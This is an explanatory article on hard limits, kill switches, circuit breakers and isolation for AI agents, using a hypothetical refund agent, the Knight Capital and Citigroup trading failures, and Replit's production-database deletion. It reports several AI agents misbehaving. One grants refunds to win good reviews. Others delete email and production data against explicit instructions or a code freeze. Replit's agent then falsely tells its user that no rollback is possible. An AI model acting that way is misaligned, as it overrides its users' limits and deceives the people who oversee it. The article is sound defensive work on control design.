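# Hard limits, kill switches and component isolation in deployed AI systems

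## How the layers of control fit together

Hard limits, kill switches and component isolation restrict what an automated system can do, whether or not its own software is working properly. Engineers used them in machinery and ordinary computing long before AI. They matter for AI mainly because of agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in many steps by calling tools such as databases, payment services or code runners. Many of these steps have side effects, meaning they change something outside the agent's own computation, for example by sending an e-mail, making a payment or deleting data. A model that is almost always right will still occasionally cause a wrong side effect, and it may cause hundreds before anyone notices, so the controls do not rely on the model's judgement.

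The example in this section is an online shop whose customer-service agent issues refunds. The shop and its figures are invented, but unauthorised refunds are a familiar fault. According to a summary by Virtuwise, Barbara Booth of CNBC reported on a customer-service AI that granted them to get positive reviews. TechTarget, a technology publisher, includes refunds outside policy among the faults that call for switching an agent off. The shop's layers of control resemble those practitioners recommend. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tested a hard stop, a spend ceiling, a pause for human approval and a breaker for persistent loops.

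### Caps on refunds

The base layer is a hard limit, also called a red-line limit. This is a fixed bound on an action that software or hardware enforces and that neither the AI nor its ordinary user can override. The shop sets hard limits of $500 on any single refund and $20,000 on total refunds in one day. A soft limit raises a warning or asks for confirmation, and the user can override it.

If the shop writes the caps only into the agent's instructions, the model will usually, but not always, follow them. ICAEW, the accountants' institute, reports that Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, had told an agent named OpenClaw to confirm before acting and had tried it on a dummy inbox. In February 2026, Yue ran it on a real inbox, which was so big that the agent lost the instruction and kept deleting e-mail until Yue switched off the computer.

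The caps belong instead at an enforcement point, which sits outside the model and allows or refuses each proposed action. Here it is a small program between the agent and the payment service. It protects the shop only if every side effect passes through it, a condition called complete mediation. If the agent can also e-mail voucher codes through a marketing tool, it can give away money without that money counting toward the caps. The enforcement point's rules must also be specific enough. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* that testers from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, got one company's internal assistant to copy private code to an outside account. The transfer was allowed because the account was on GitHub, an approved domain.

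The cap per refund stops a single large mistake, such as a slipped decimal point that turns $45 into $4,500. It doesn't stop a thousand refunds of $45 each, so the daily cap limits the total. Neither cap checks whether a customer was owed the money, so a fault that gives away $15,000 a day can continue indefinitely without reaching the daily cap. A fault that does reach it has already cost $20,000.

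### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker sits above the caps. It automatically cuts off a component when a measured signal crosses a threshold, and may later test whether to reconnect the component. The shop could measure refunds per minute, the share of requests the agent approves, or the number of refunds to one account. If the agent usually issues one or two refunds a minute, a jump to ten is suspicious well before the day's total nears $20,000.

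Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a proxy, a program that stands in front of an operation. The names of its states come from electrical wiring, so a closed breaker lets requests through and an open one blocks them. While closed, the proxy counts recent failures. If the count exceeds a threshold within a given period, the proxy opens and starts a timer. Until the timer expires, it returns an error immediately without attempting the operation. It then becomes half-open and lets a limited number of requests through as a trial. If the trial requests succeed, the breaker closes, and if they fail, it opens again.

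Programmers developed the circuit breaker for a somewhat different problem. *Circuit breaker pattern*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division (AWS), gives the example of an order service calling a payment service that has begun to time out. Time-outs are easy to count, but a refund agent's bad refunds all go through without any error. The shop therefore has to choose another signal of failure, and the breaker will miss any fault that doesn't change that signal. The half-open state also needs more care, because a trial refund pays out real money, while a trial call to a struggling server does little harm. It would be prudent to have a clerk check each trial refund before the breaker closes. AWS recommends letting administrators force a breaker open or closed, which would let the clerk hold it open for as long as the check takes.

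A single breaker for the whole agent would also let bad refunds on one product line cut off refunds on all the others. Separate breakers for each line reduce the blast radius, which is the share of users, requests or functions that one fault affects. However, they also mean more thresholds to set and keep up to date.

### The kill switch

Some faults cross no threshold. Refunds given in return for good reviews might be ordinary in size, number and timing, but a person reading the transcripts would quickly recognise the problem. That person needs a kill switch, which immediately stops a component, an agent or a whole system outside the normal shutdown procedure.

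The kill switch descends from the emergency stop in factories, and the earliest emergency stops did not always stop the machinery directly. Old Schwamb Mill's *Call the Engineer* (2023) describes a push button in the mill's glue room that signalled to the engineer in the basement of a barn across the lane. According to the instructions on the wall, one bell called the engineer and three meant "Emergency Stop at once". If the engineer had been out of earshot, the machinery would have kept running.

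Nathan Nash of Westerly, Rhode Island, patented one of a class of devices that could stop an engine without the engineer. His November 1894 specification, *Stopping apparatus for engines* (on Google Patents), places push buttons at stations around a factory. Pressing any button closed a circuit and energised a pair of electromagnets, which released a weighted arm. The arm fell and shut a valve in the steam pipe, separate from the throttle used to start and stop the engine in ordinary use. *Prevention of Accidents*, an undated clipping from the trade journal Iron Age, describes similar buttons in steel mills, where one touch stopped a whole department. It says the machines had to be stopped quickly because the injury to someone caught in one was likely to grow in direct proportion to the time before it stopped.

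Nash's circuit carried no current until somebody pressed the button, so a broken wire would have disabled the button without anyone noticing. DigiKey's *What are the attributes of an emergency stop pushbutton?* rejects such normally open switches for this reason. In a modern emergency stop, current flows all the time and pressing the button interrupts it, so a broken wire also stops the machine. The modern button also latches, and Torzillo explains in the magazine Machine Design that someone has to twist it, pull it or turn a key before the machine can restart.

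Most of this carries over to software. The refund agent's kill switch should have its own route to the payment service, as Nash's valve was separate from the throttle, and it should stay off until a person resets it, whereas a circuit breaker may reconnect by itself. TechTarget places the switch outside the model's reasoning loop so that the agent cannot override it. For a misbehaving refund agent, it suggests disabling the agent, revoking its access to tools and halting its current sessions. TechTarget's claim that an agent with the option to ignore a kill command will ignore it seems too strong as a generalization. But Yue's agent lost an instruction with no sign of a motive, and the possibility of such a lapse is reason enough to keep the switch outside the model's control.

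Revoking an agent's access leaves other users unaffected only if the agent has its own credentials. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* (2026) observes that an agent that pays a vendor twice does so with a real employee or system login. If the refund agent shares a login with the shop's clerks, revoking that login stops the clerks as well. PYMNTS also reports that the security company CrowdStrike has introduced a commercial kill switch for agents and that Microsoft and Cisco are building their own safeguards.

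### The manual refund desk

When the agent is off, customers are still owed refunds, and none of the lower layers can issue them. The shop therefore keeps a manual refund desk. This is a simple case of component isolation, which means separating the parts of a system so that when one fails, or people correct it or turn it off, the others keep working. The desk needs its own login, its own connection to the payment service, and staff. If the agent handles 600 requests a day and a clerk can handle 60, two clerks will clear a fifth of the requests and the rest will wait.

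Firms that have moved customer support to AI may struggle to staff a human fallback desk for emergencies. Fortune (2025) reported that the payments company Klarna was reinvesting in human support after its chief executive concluded that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna was concerned about everyday service rather than emergencies, but the same staff would have to run a fallback desk.

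The desk also affects safety indirectly. If switching off the agent means nobody gets a refund, a duty manager will reasonably want to be certain before doing it, and the losses continue in the meantime.

### How much a fault can cost

Exposure is the most that the shop can lose before a faulty agent stops. It is at most the smaller of two quantities:

exposure = min(C, v × r × t)

Here C is the cumulative cap, v is the value per action, r is the number of actions per minute, and t is the number of minutes needed to detect the fault, decide what to do and stop the agent. Actions already under way count towards the loss, so t has to run until the last of them is complete. For example, a refund that the payment service has accepted will still be paid if the stop command arrives a second later.

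Suppose the agent starts issuing wrongful refunds of $500 at ten a minute, and thirty minutes pass before it is stopped. Without a cap, the loss would be $500 × 10 × 30 = $150,000. A daily cap of $20,000 limits the exposure to that amount, which the agent reaches in four minutes. Staff who take longer than that to respond can't reduce that day's loss, but they can still prevent another the next day. A circuit breaker that trips after two minutes would hold the loss to $10,000, but the shop should plan for $20,000 because the breaker might not trip.

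The cap gives this protection only if the enforcement point counts each refund as it approves it. Suppose it waits for the payment service to confirm, and the counter stands at $19,500 when forty requests for $500 arrive together. Each request passes the check because the others haven't been counted yet, and the day's total reaches $39,500. If the cap resets at midnight, a fault that begins at 11.45 p.m. can use up one day's allowance before midnight and the next day's shortly after, for a total of $40,000. Applying the cap to a rolling 24-hour total prevents this.

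Incidents differ in which factor causes most of the damage, such as the cost of each call or the rate of calls. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a Mandiant report about an agent that reconciled a financial company's accounts. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, its formatting tool failed, and it retried in a loop, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. Each call cost only about $3, but the agent made at least 250 calls a minute. A hard spending limit of $1,000 would have stopped it in little more than a minute.

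In another case the rate of spending was modest but the delay was long. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account to scan a hobbyist network. The agent launched five large servers, then repeated the set-up and duplicated them. The bill came to $6,531.30 in about a day, or roughly $4.50 a minute, and the operator found out from a card charge. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. Amazon's billing data lag by up to 24 hours, so a budget alert that depends on them cannot keep the delay t short. The log of server launches is available within minutes, so an alert on launches would have cut t, and a rule against expensive servers would have cut the spending rate v.

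A figure labelled as a cap does not always stop spending, and one that doesn't cannot be used as C in the formula to estimate exposure. Morales, writing for Tom's Hardware, reported on a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget whose bill reached $18,000 after an attacker used a forgotten public key to send 60,000 requests. The account had a $1,400 spending cap, but it did not stop the charges.

### When layers fail together

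Adding layers is attractive because their protection multiplies if they fail independently. Suppose the circuit breaker misses 1 bad episode in 100, and the staff with the kill switch also miss 1 in 100. If those failures are independent, both will miss 1 bad episode in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100).

Now suppose that a shared fault disables both of them 1 time in 1,000. The chance that both miss becomes

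1/1,000 + (999/1,000 × 1/10,000) ≈ 11/10,000

which is eleven times as high. The shared fault accounts for ten of the eleven, and this changes where effort is worth spending. A third layer that also misses 1 in 100, and that the same fault also disables, would bring the figure down only to about 10 in 10,000. Halving the frequency of the shared fault would bring it down to about 6. These numbers are illustrative, and a real shop would struggle to estimate any of them, shared faults least of all. But the general result does not require precise inputs: once layers are individually good, what they have in common dominates.

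Shared faults are easy to build in by accident. If the breaker and the staff's dashboard both take refund amounts from the agent's own log, an error in the log makes both wrong. TechTarget gives the example of a kill switch that works over a network, where a network problem can block the switch and leave a malfunctioning agent running. Hemingway recommends keeping the controls' state in Redis, a fast database that many programs can share. This is convenient for stopping a whole fleet of agents, but if the daily total, the breaker's state and the kill switch's setting are all in one such database, its failure affects all three.

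How bad that is depends on what each control does when something it relies on breaks. There are three common choices:

- To fail open is to carry on without the broken part. The enforcement point cannot reach the counter that holds the day's total, and it approves refunds anyway.
- To fail closed is to refuse to proceed. The agent loses contact with the system that controls its kill switch, and it locks itself until the connection returns.
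- To fail stale is to use the last version known to work. A new file of refund rules turns out to be corrupt, and the enforcement point keeps applying yesterday's file.

Failing stale resembles rollback, which returns a component to an earlier version known to work. But a system that fails stale never adopts the bad version, and it keeps the old one automatically.

Hemingway recommends failing closed, which seems the right default for anything that guards money. But every brief database fault then stops refunds and sends customers to the manual desk, so a shop with an unreliable database and two clerks will be under pressure to relax the rule. Failing stale is a reasonable compromise for refund rules, which change slowly, but a poor one for the day's running total. An enforcement point that keeps reading a total of $3,000 from this morning will go on approving refunds all afternoon, as if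 it had failed open.

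## Order limits in automated trading: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

In August 2012 an abandoned piece of code caused about 45 minutes of unintended trading at the US broker Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million. In May 2022 Citigroup's London brokerage sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake because someone typed a number into the wrong box. Neither case involved modern AI, but both are useful for thinking about AI agents because regulators published what each layer of control did, limit by limit and in places minute by minute.

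### Knight's order router

The fullest account of Knight's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Some of this went through a router called SMARS, which received "parent" orders from other Knight systems, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges.

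A router of this kind needs a way to stop once a parent order is complete. An old function named Power Peg had done this by counting the shares already traded. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could not stop, but nobody noticed because nothing used it.

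In 2012 Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated the old function. From 27 July its staff installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

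Power Peg processed 212 customer orders on 1 August and kept sending child orders for each one, however many shares Knight had already traded. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling more than 397 million shares. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and it had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

Knight's $460 million loss averages about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. The loss cannot have built up that evenly, because it also depended on the prices at which Knight closed its positions. In the exposure formula, the average is the value per action, about $115 per trade, multiplied by the rate, nearly 90,000 trades a minute. A typical trade was for only about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each order would probably have stopped none of them.

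### The controls around the router

Knight had controls against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled customers' orders internally, all of which came before the router. The 212 customer orders passed those checks because they were valid. The fault arose afterwards, and Knight had no adequate check between the router and the exchanges. In the terms used for AI agents, the child orders were side effects that did not pass through an effective enforcement point.

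The missing check could have been simple. The SEC's example is a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. Another part of Knight's order-handling system had detected that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this information to the router.

The router had a price limit that kept each parent order and its child orders within 9.5 percent of the best market quote when the parent order arrived. This limit did not cover orders, including the 212, that Knight received before the market opened and intended for the opening auction. Even if it had covered them, it would have let the child orders through as long as the best quote moved by less than 9.5 percent.

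Knight also had a $2 million position limit on its 33 Account, which held trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled order. But Knight had not connected the account to any control that could block orders, and staff were only supposed to know the limit. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have tripped almost at once.

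Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, displayed positions after trades had taken place but did not show position limits, so staff had to know them. It sent no automatic alerts, lagged when trading was heavy, and had no link to order entry. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account held positions from several sources. One trading group at Knight did have strategies that shut down automatically when they passed set limits on profit and loss.

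### The warning e-mails and the attempted repair

Knight had a chance to find the fault before it lost any money. Some retail orders for pre-market trading also went through the router that morning, and from about 8:01 an internal system responded by sending automatic e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

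After the market opened, the technology team tried to find the cause while the router kept sending orders. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers also still had Power Peg, so further customer orders activated it there.

A rollback is usually a sensible response to a new fault, but Knight had not tested whether Power Peg still worked. The team also attempted the repair before disconnecting the router. Disconnecting it first would have kept the wrong diagnosis from causing more trades. It would also have blocked many orders that were presumably good, because the router carried about 1 percent of all trading in listed US shares. Still, at $10 million a minute, ten minutes of diagnosis with the router connected cost about $100 million. The SEC found that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning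 system but had none.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC had adopted a rule against this type of failure in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, applies to brokers and dealers with access to the markets. It requires them to have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent two kinds of order from entering the market:

- orders that would exceed credit or capital thresholds set in advance, added up for each customer and for the firm as a whole
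- erroneous orders, meaning orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period, or that appear to be duplicates

The firm must also describe its controls in writing, review their effectiveness at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify each year that they comply. The controls must act before an order enters the market, so a monitor like PMON that shows positions afterwards does not satisfy the rule.

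Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what was, according to the SEC (2013), the first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which suggests that Knight already had ample financial reason to prevent such an event but had not seen the danger. Its compliance department had reviewed the controls before the rule took effect in July 2011 and found them satisfactory. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

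Knight had responded just as narrowly to an earlier incident. In October 2011 one of its desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's London brokerage had many more limits, and some of them stopped very large sums. Two British regulators investigated it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees firms' conduct in the markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees their financial soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the limits' values and the times of events, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also describes four years of earlier warnings.

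On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked to sell futures on a world share index. A trader set out to offset part of Citigroup's resulting exposure by selling a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The tool that could have broken the index down into its component stocks was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order management system. The system had one field for the dollar value of a basket and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

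The screen also displayed the basket's value at a reference price, which could have exposed the error. The data feed for that price was down, so the software used −1 instead and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million. An empty field would have been safer. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader checked only this one.

### One pop-up with 711 warnings

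At 08:56 the system displayed a single pop-up with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible, and the trader would have had to scroll through 39 more screenfuls to read the rest. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 hard blocks, or hard limits, and 646 soft blocks among the warnings. The pop-up had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader clicked the first without scrolling down.

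Most of the soft warnings were for single orders worth more than $50 million or larger than 30 percent of the stock's normal daily trading volume. The warning for the whole basket, which had a soft limit of $100 million, should have been the most useful, but it was at the bottom of the list and did not give the total. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the bank's term for the total value of a basket). The missing market data had therefore disabled both the figure the trader relied on and the warning that should have caught a mistake in it.

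A second pop-up then asked for final confirmation, and the trader clicked "OK". This pop-up did show the total that remained after the hard blocks, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell.

The bank's earlier record suggests that the cause was warning fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings because most turn out not to matter, rather than simply one person's carelessness. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up about price limits that turned out to signal a real problem. The trader explained that traders often received this pop-up because of issues with market data and limit prices. Three months earlier, the bank's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

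The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) recommends that traders have to do something active to override a soft block, such as entering the order's details again. Whether this would have worked at Citigroup depends on which details the trader would have had to enter. A trader asked for the quantity might well have typed 58 million again. A request for the total value in dollars would have been more likely to reveal the error, provided that the system had the market data to check the answer.

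### What the limits stopped and what they let through

The hard blocks rejected any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. Of the 349 orders, they stopped 58 worth a total of $248 billion. The rest got through because the limit was so high. The average order would have been worth about $166,000 in the basket the trader intended, but was about $1.3 billion in the erroneous one, still below the $2 billion limit.

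The FCA has published two sets of figures for what happened next. In its press release, the FCA (2024) reported that controls blocked $255 billion and that $189 billion went on to a trading algorithm. The final notice also refers to $196 billion of orders generated for execution. The figures are consistent, because they describe different stages:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
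| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on to the electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by that system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Received for execution | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after execution began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The $255 billion is the sum of the $248 billion and the $7 billion. The last seven orders failed because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday, so counting them as a success for the bank's limits is generous.

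Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket. The equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, and in 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The erroneous basket was 111 times that amount. The FCA concluded that the incident would not have occurred if London had had the same control.

The route the trader used also lacked a second hard limit. Orders sent directly to the market could not exceed 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume, but this limit did not apply to orders sent through the bank's trading algorithms. The FCA found that the limit would have stopped every order in the basket. Citigroup had already built both of the limits it needed but had not applied them to every desk and route.

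### Fourteen minutes of selling

The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day in line with normal trading volumes. It started at 08:56:40 and had sold $1.4 billion of shares by 09:10:30, when the trader cancelled the orders. This was less than 1 percent of the $189 billion it had received. The algorithm limited the rate of selling, although nobody had chosen it as a safety measure. A main index of European shares outside Britain nonetheless fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million for each minute of selling.

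Automatic controls in the trading system suspended 242 orders during this time. One control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. The threshold had been 5 percent until March 2020, when staff raised it to 15 percent because the start of the Covid pandemic had made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed it again before the incident. At 15 percent, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion, and the FCA found that a 5 percent threshold would have suspended more.

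The staff responsible for monitoring the orders reacted more slowly than the automatic controls. The desk that normally monitored these orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over at 08:48 to another desk, which usually looked after orders from outside clients. Within six seconds of the start of trading, that desk's screen showed 284 alerts, each for an order worth more than $25 million. The desk did not escalate them. As share prices fell, it called other trading desks and checked the newswires to find out what had happened.

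A separate team was responsible for monitoring disorderly markets, but its system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team sent an e-mail about the other eight at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader discovered the error more or less by chance at 09:07, when he or she opened a risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade and saw a large and rapidly growing short position in European shares. The trader then needed several attempts to cancel the orders. About a quarter of the selling time came after the trader noticed that something was wrong, so even an attentive monitor could not have prevented the whole loss without a faster way to stop the selling.

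The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000. Both fines include a 30 percent discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

One of the earlier incidents it describes closely resembles Knight's. In January 2021 the bank asked its technology staff to switch off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the router's check for duplicate orders. In May the router began sending orders for one stock at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed first, since the disabled check produced no alerts at the bank. Staff stopped the orders by cancelling the parent order, but by then the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders.

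### Whether hard limits block legitimate trades

The usual objection to hard limits is that a limit that cannot be overridden will also stop very large trades that are genuine. For example, in May 2018 a client wanted to move its shareholdings to Citigroup from another bank, so Citigroup had to place matching orders to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because it did not accept single orders above €20 million.

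Staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction. Without a matching sale, this purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. A hard limit had blocked a legitimate trade, and the hurried workaround caused the loss. Citigroup later changed its system to check orders against each exchange's limits.

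This is a reason to set limits well above normal business and to tell traders about them beforehand. It is a weaker argument against limiting the total. The $4 billion limit in New York was 69 times the size of the basket the London trader intended, and nearly four times the exposure of about $1.1 billion the trader expected from the client's whole trade that morning. The limit could have rejected the erroneous basket without interfering with either.

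A $4 billion limit would miss smaller errors. If the trader had typed one extra zero in the correct field, the basket would have been worth $580 million, and the limit would not have stopped it. Only soft blocks could have caught that error, so it matters that traders read them.

Limits relative to a stock's usual trading volume reduce the conflict further. An order for 500,000 shares is ordinary in a stock that trades 20 million shares a day but exceeds the entire daily volume of a stock that trades 400,000. A fixed limit in shares or dollars must be too strict for the first stock or too loose for the second, whereas a limit of 95 percent of average daily volume blocks only the second order.

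### How firms set, raise and override limits

EU rules require hard limits on algorithmic trading. According to ESMA, a firm should in principle limit the price, value and volume of orders, the number of messages it sends, and the number of times an algorithm can repeat a trade before someone has to re-enable it. ESMA expects the trading, risk and compliance departments to set the limits together, using quantitative data and recording their reasons. The departments should consider how liquid and volatile each instrument is, and how much risk the firm is willing to take.

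Several limits usually have to work together. After the incident, Citigroup cut its hard limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million, but 349 orders just below the new limit would still add up to $87 billion. The bank also introduced a $4 billion limit on baskets in London, extended the 95 percent volume limit to orders that pass through its algorithms, and returned the price threshold to 5 percent.

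Sometimes a firm has good reason to raise a limit, as Citigroup arguably did in March 2020. But a temporary increase can become permanent if nobody is responsible for reversing it. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes a better practice for credit limits in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The firm approves and documents each requested increase, then later returns the limit to its original value. Some firms automate the return, and FINRA advises them to check that the automation works.

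Whether a limit is hard also depends on who can change it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients. The bank's policy required approval from a risk committee, but the traders did not know this and never obtained it. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that 31 of the changes were increases. The software enforced the limit, but the traders it was supposed to restrain could set its value.

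ESMA does not regard a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. It also says traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the blocked order into smaller ones. A firm can still let an unusual trade through, but only after thoroughly reviewing the limit with its risk and compliance departments. Where possible, firms should write the limits into the algorithm's code.

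Overriding a soft block should be easier than overriding a hard one, but it should still take some effort. FINRA describes firms whose staff follow written steps and record why they released an order. A supervisor then reviews those reasons separately. This takes time, so it works only if soft blocks are fairly rare. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control triggers. If a soft limit triggers many times a day and traders always override it, the limit is probably too low, and traders learn to ignore the other limits as well.

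### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews suggest that most trading firms now have the basic limits. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many enforced these controls on an internal server, so that an order that breached them could not leave the firm, a check that Knight lacked. However, the review relied largely on the firms' own assessments and documents, along with data requests and meetings, which provide weaker evidence than testing the systems with deliberately faulty orders.

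The weaknesses it found were mostly organisational. At some firms it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand well how they worked. Some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA later disclosed, in a reply to a freedom of information request (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025), that it had used formal attestations with two firms to make sure they improved.

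FINRA still finds gaps in US brokers' controls on orders. Some brokers exclude certain types of order from their price controls, much as Knight's price limit excluded orders for the opening auction. Others rely on limits supplied by a vendor or an exchange without understanding how they work. FINRA's advice includes testing whether hard blocks trigger when an order exceeds a limit.

ESMA's briefing followed an EU-wide review that began after a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022, apparently the one that accompanied Citigroup's sale. The review found that most firms had built in pre-trade controls but managed them differently and not always robustly. ESMA now expects firms to limit the volume or value of both parent and child orders, and to check that the child orders do not add up to more than the parent, a check that would have stopped Knight's loop. ESMA also expects alerts from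 the controls to reach staff who monitor trading in real time and can, if necessary, use the kill function that EU rules require. The briefing is not binding, but the Dutch regulator AFM, in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), called on firms to build ESMA's expectations into their risk management.

The briefing also covers AI, which some firms use to produce trading signals through reinforcement learning, deep learning or generative models. Conventional algorithms then act on these signals, often with no human involved. When firms set their limits, ESMA wants them to allow for the full range of signals such a system might produce. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material, untested change in a model's behaviour, and says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining a machine learning component.

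## Limits on what an AI agent may delete or spend: Replit's database and capped payment credentials

Knight and Citigroup lost money over many minutes, so a faster reaction would have saved some of it. An AI agent with access to a database can delete the data with a single command, before a circuit breaker has anything to count. Protection against deletion therefore requires either a limit that refuses the command or a copy of the data that the command did not reach. Payments are more like trading, because each purchase is usually small and most of the damage comes from repetition.

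### What Replit's agent deleted

Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", in which a user describes an application in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin used it to develop an application for members of SaaStr, the community he founded for people who build software businesses. After about nine days the agent deleted the production database, which held the live data.

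SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) gave similar figures and reported that the agent was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. But the freeze consisted only of instructions to the agent. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some of its database queries returned nothing. It could reach live data from a development session because the preview and live versions of the application shared one database, which Lemkin had not expected.

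The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July saying the rollback "did work". SaaStr also describes the recovery as successful, but says the agent's false answer nearly prevented it. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Anyone in Lemkin's position should ask the provider, not the agent, what is recoverable.

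Accounts differ on the context of the eleven warnings that Lemkin gave the agent in capital letters. SaaStr connects them with the code freeze. The Register quotes Lemkin mentioning them in a video about the agent's other errors, which included creating a database of 4,000 fictional people. In either case, the agent did what Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to do.

### What Replit then enforced in software

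On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by NDTV that an agent in development had deleted production data, and wrote that this "should never be possible". Replit promised separate databases for development and production, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported soon afterwards that the change was in beta testing.

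By December 2026, according to Replit's documentation, the agent could edit the development database but not the production one. It read live data through a replica, a continuously updated, read-only copy. When the agent added or removed a table in development, the change reached production only when the user published the application. Replit flagged changes that could remove data, let the user test them on a copy of production, and applied them only after the user approved.

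The user can still approve a harmful change. Someone who renames a table has to confirm during publishing that it is a rename, or Replit drops the data in it. Many of Replit's customers are not programmers and may not understand the question. If they get it wrong, Replit can by default restore the production database to any second in the previous seven days. The user can shorten that period to six hours or turn the feature off. Rolling back the agent's work to an earlier checkpoint restores only the code and the development database, so checkpoints do not protect production data.

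Replit's restriction also covers only the production database that Replit manages. Some applications use an outside database and keep its password among the project's stored secrets, which the agent can check. An agent that finds a working password there may be able to reach live data despite the restriction. Older projects had a related problem because copying an application also copied its database connection, so both applications used the same data. Replit did not shut down the last of these shared databases until June 2026.

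The code freeze proved harder to enforce. Lemkin wrote on 20 July that there was no way to enforce one, and that the agent had broken the latest freeze within seconds of an earlier post. Replit responded with a planning mode that lets the user discuss the project without the agent changing anything. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it was a true freeze. A true freeze would withdraw the agent's permission to write files and publish until a person restored it.

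### Why a warning is not a limit

An instruction is part of the text a model uses to choose its next step. It makes a forbidden action less likely, and a clearer or more emphatic instruction may make it even less likely. A hard limit acts on the proposed action itself, so it works just as well if the model misunderstood the instruction, lost it or never received it.

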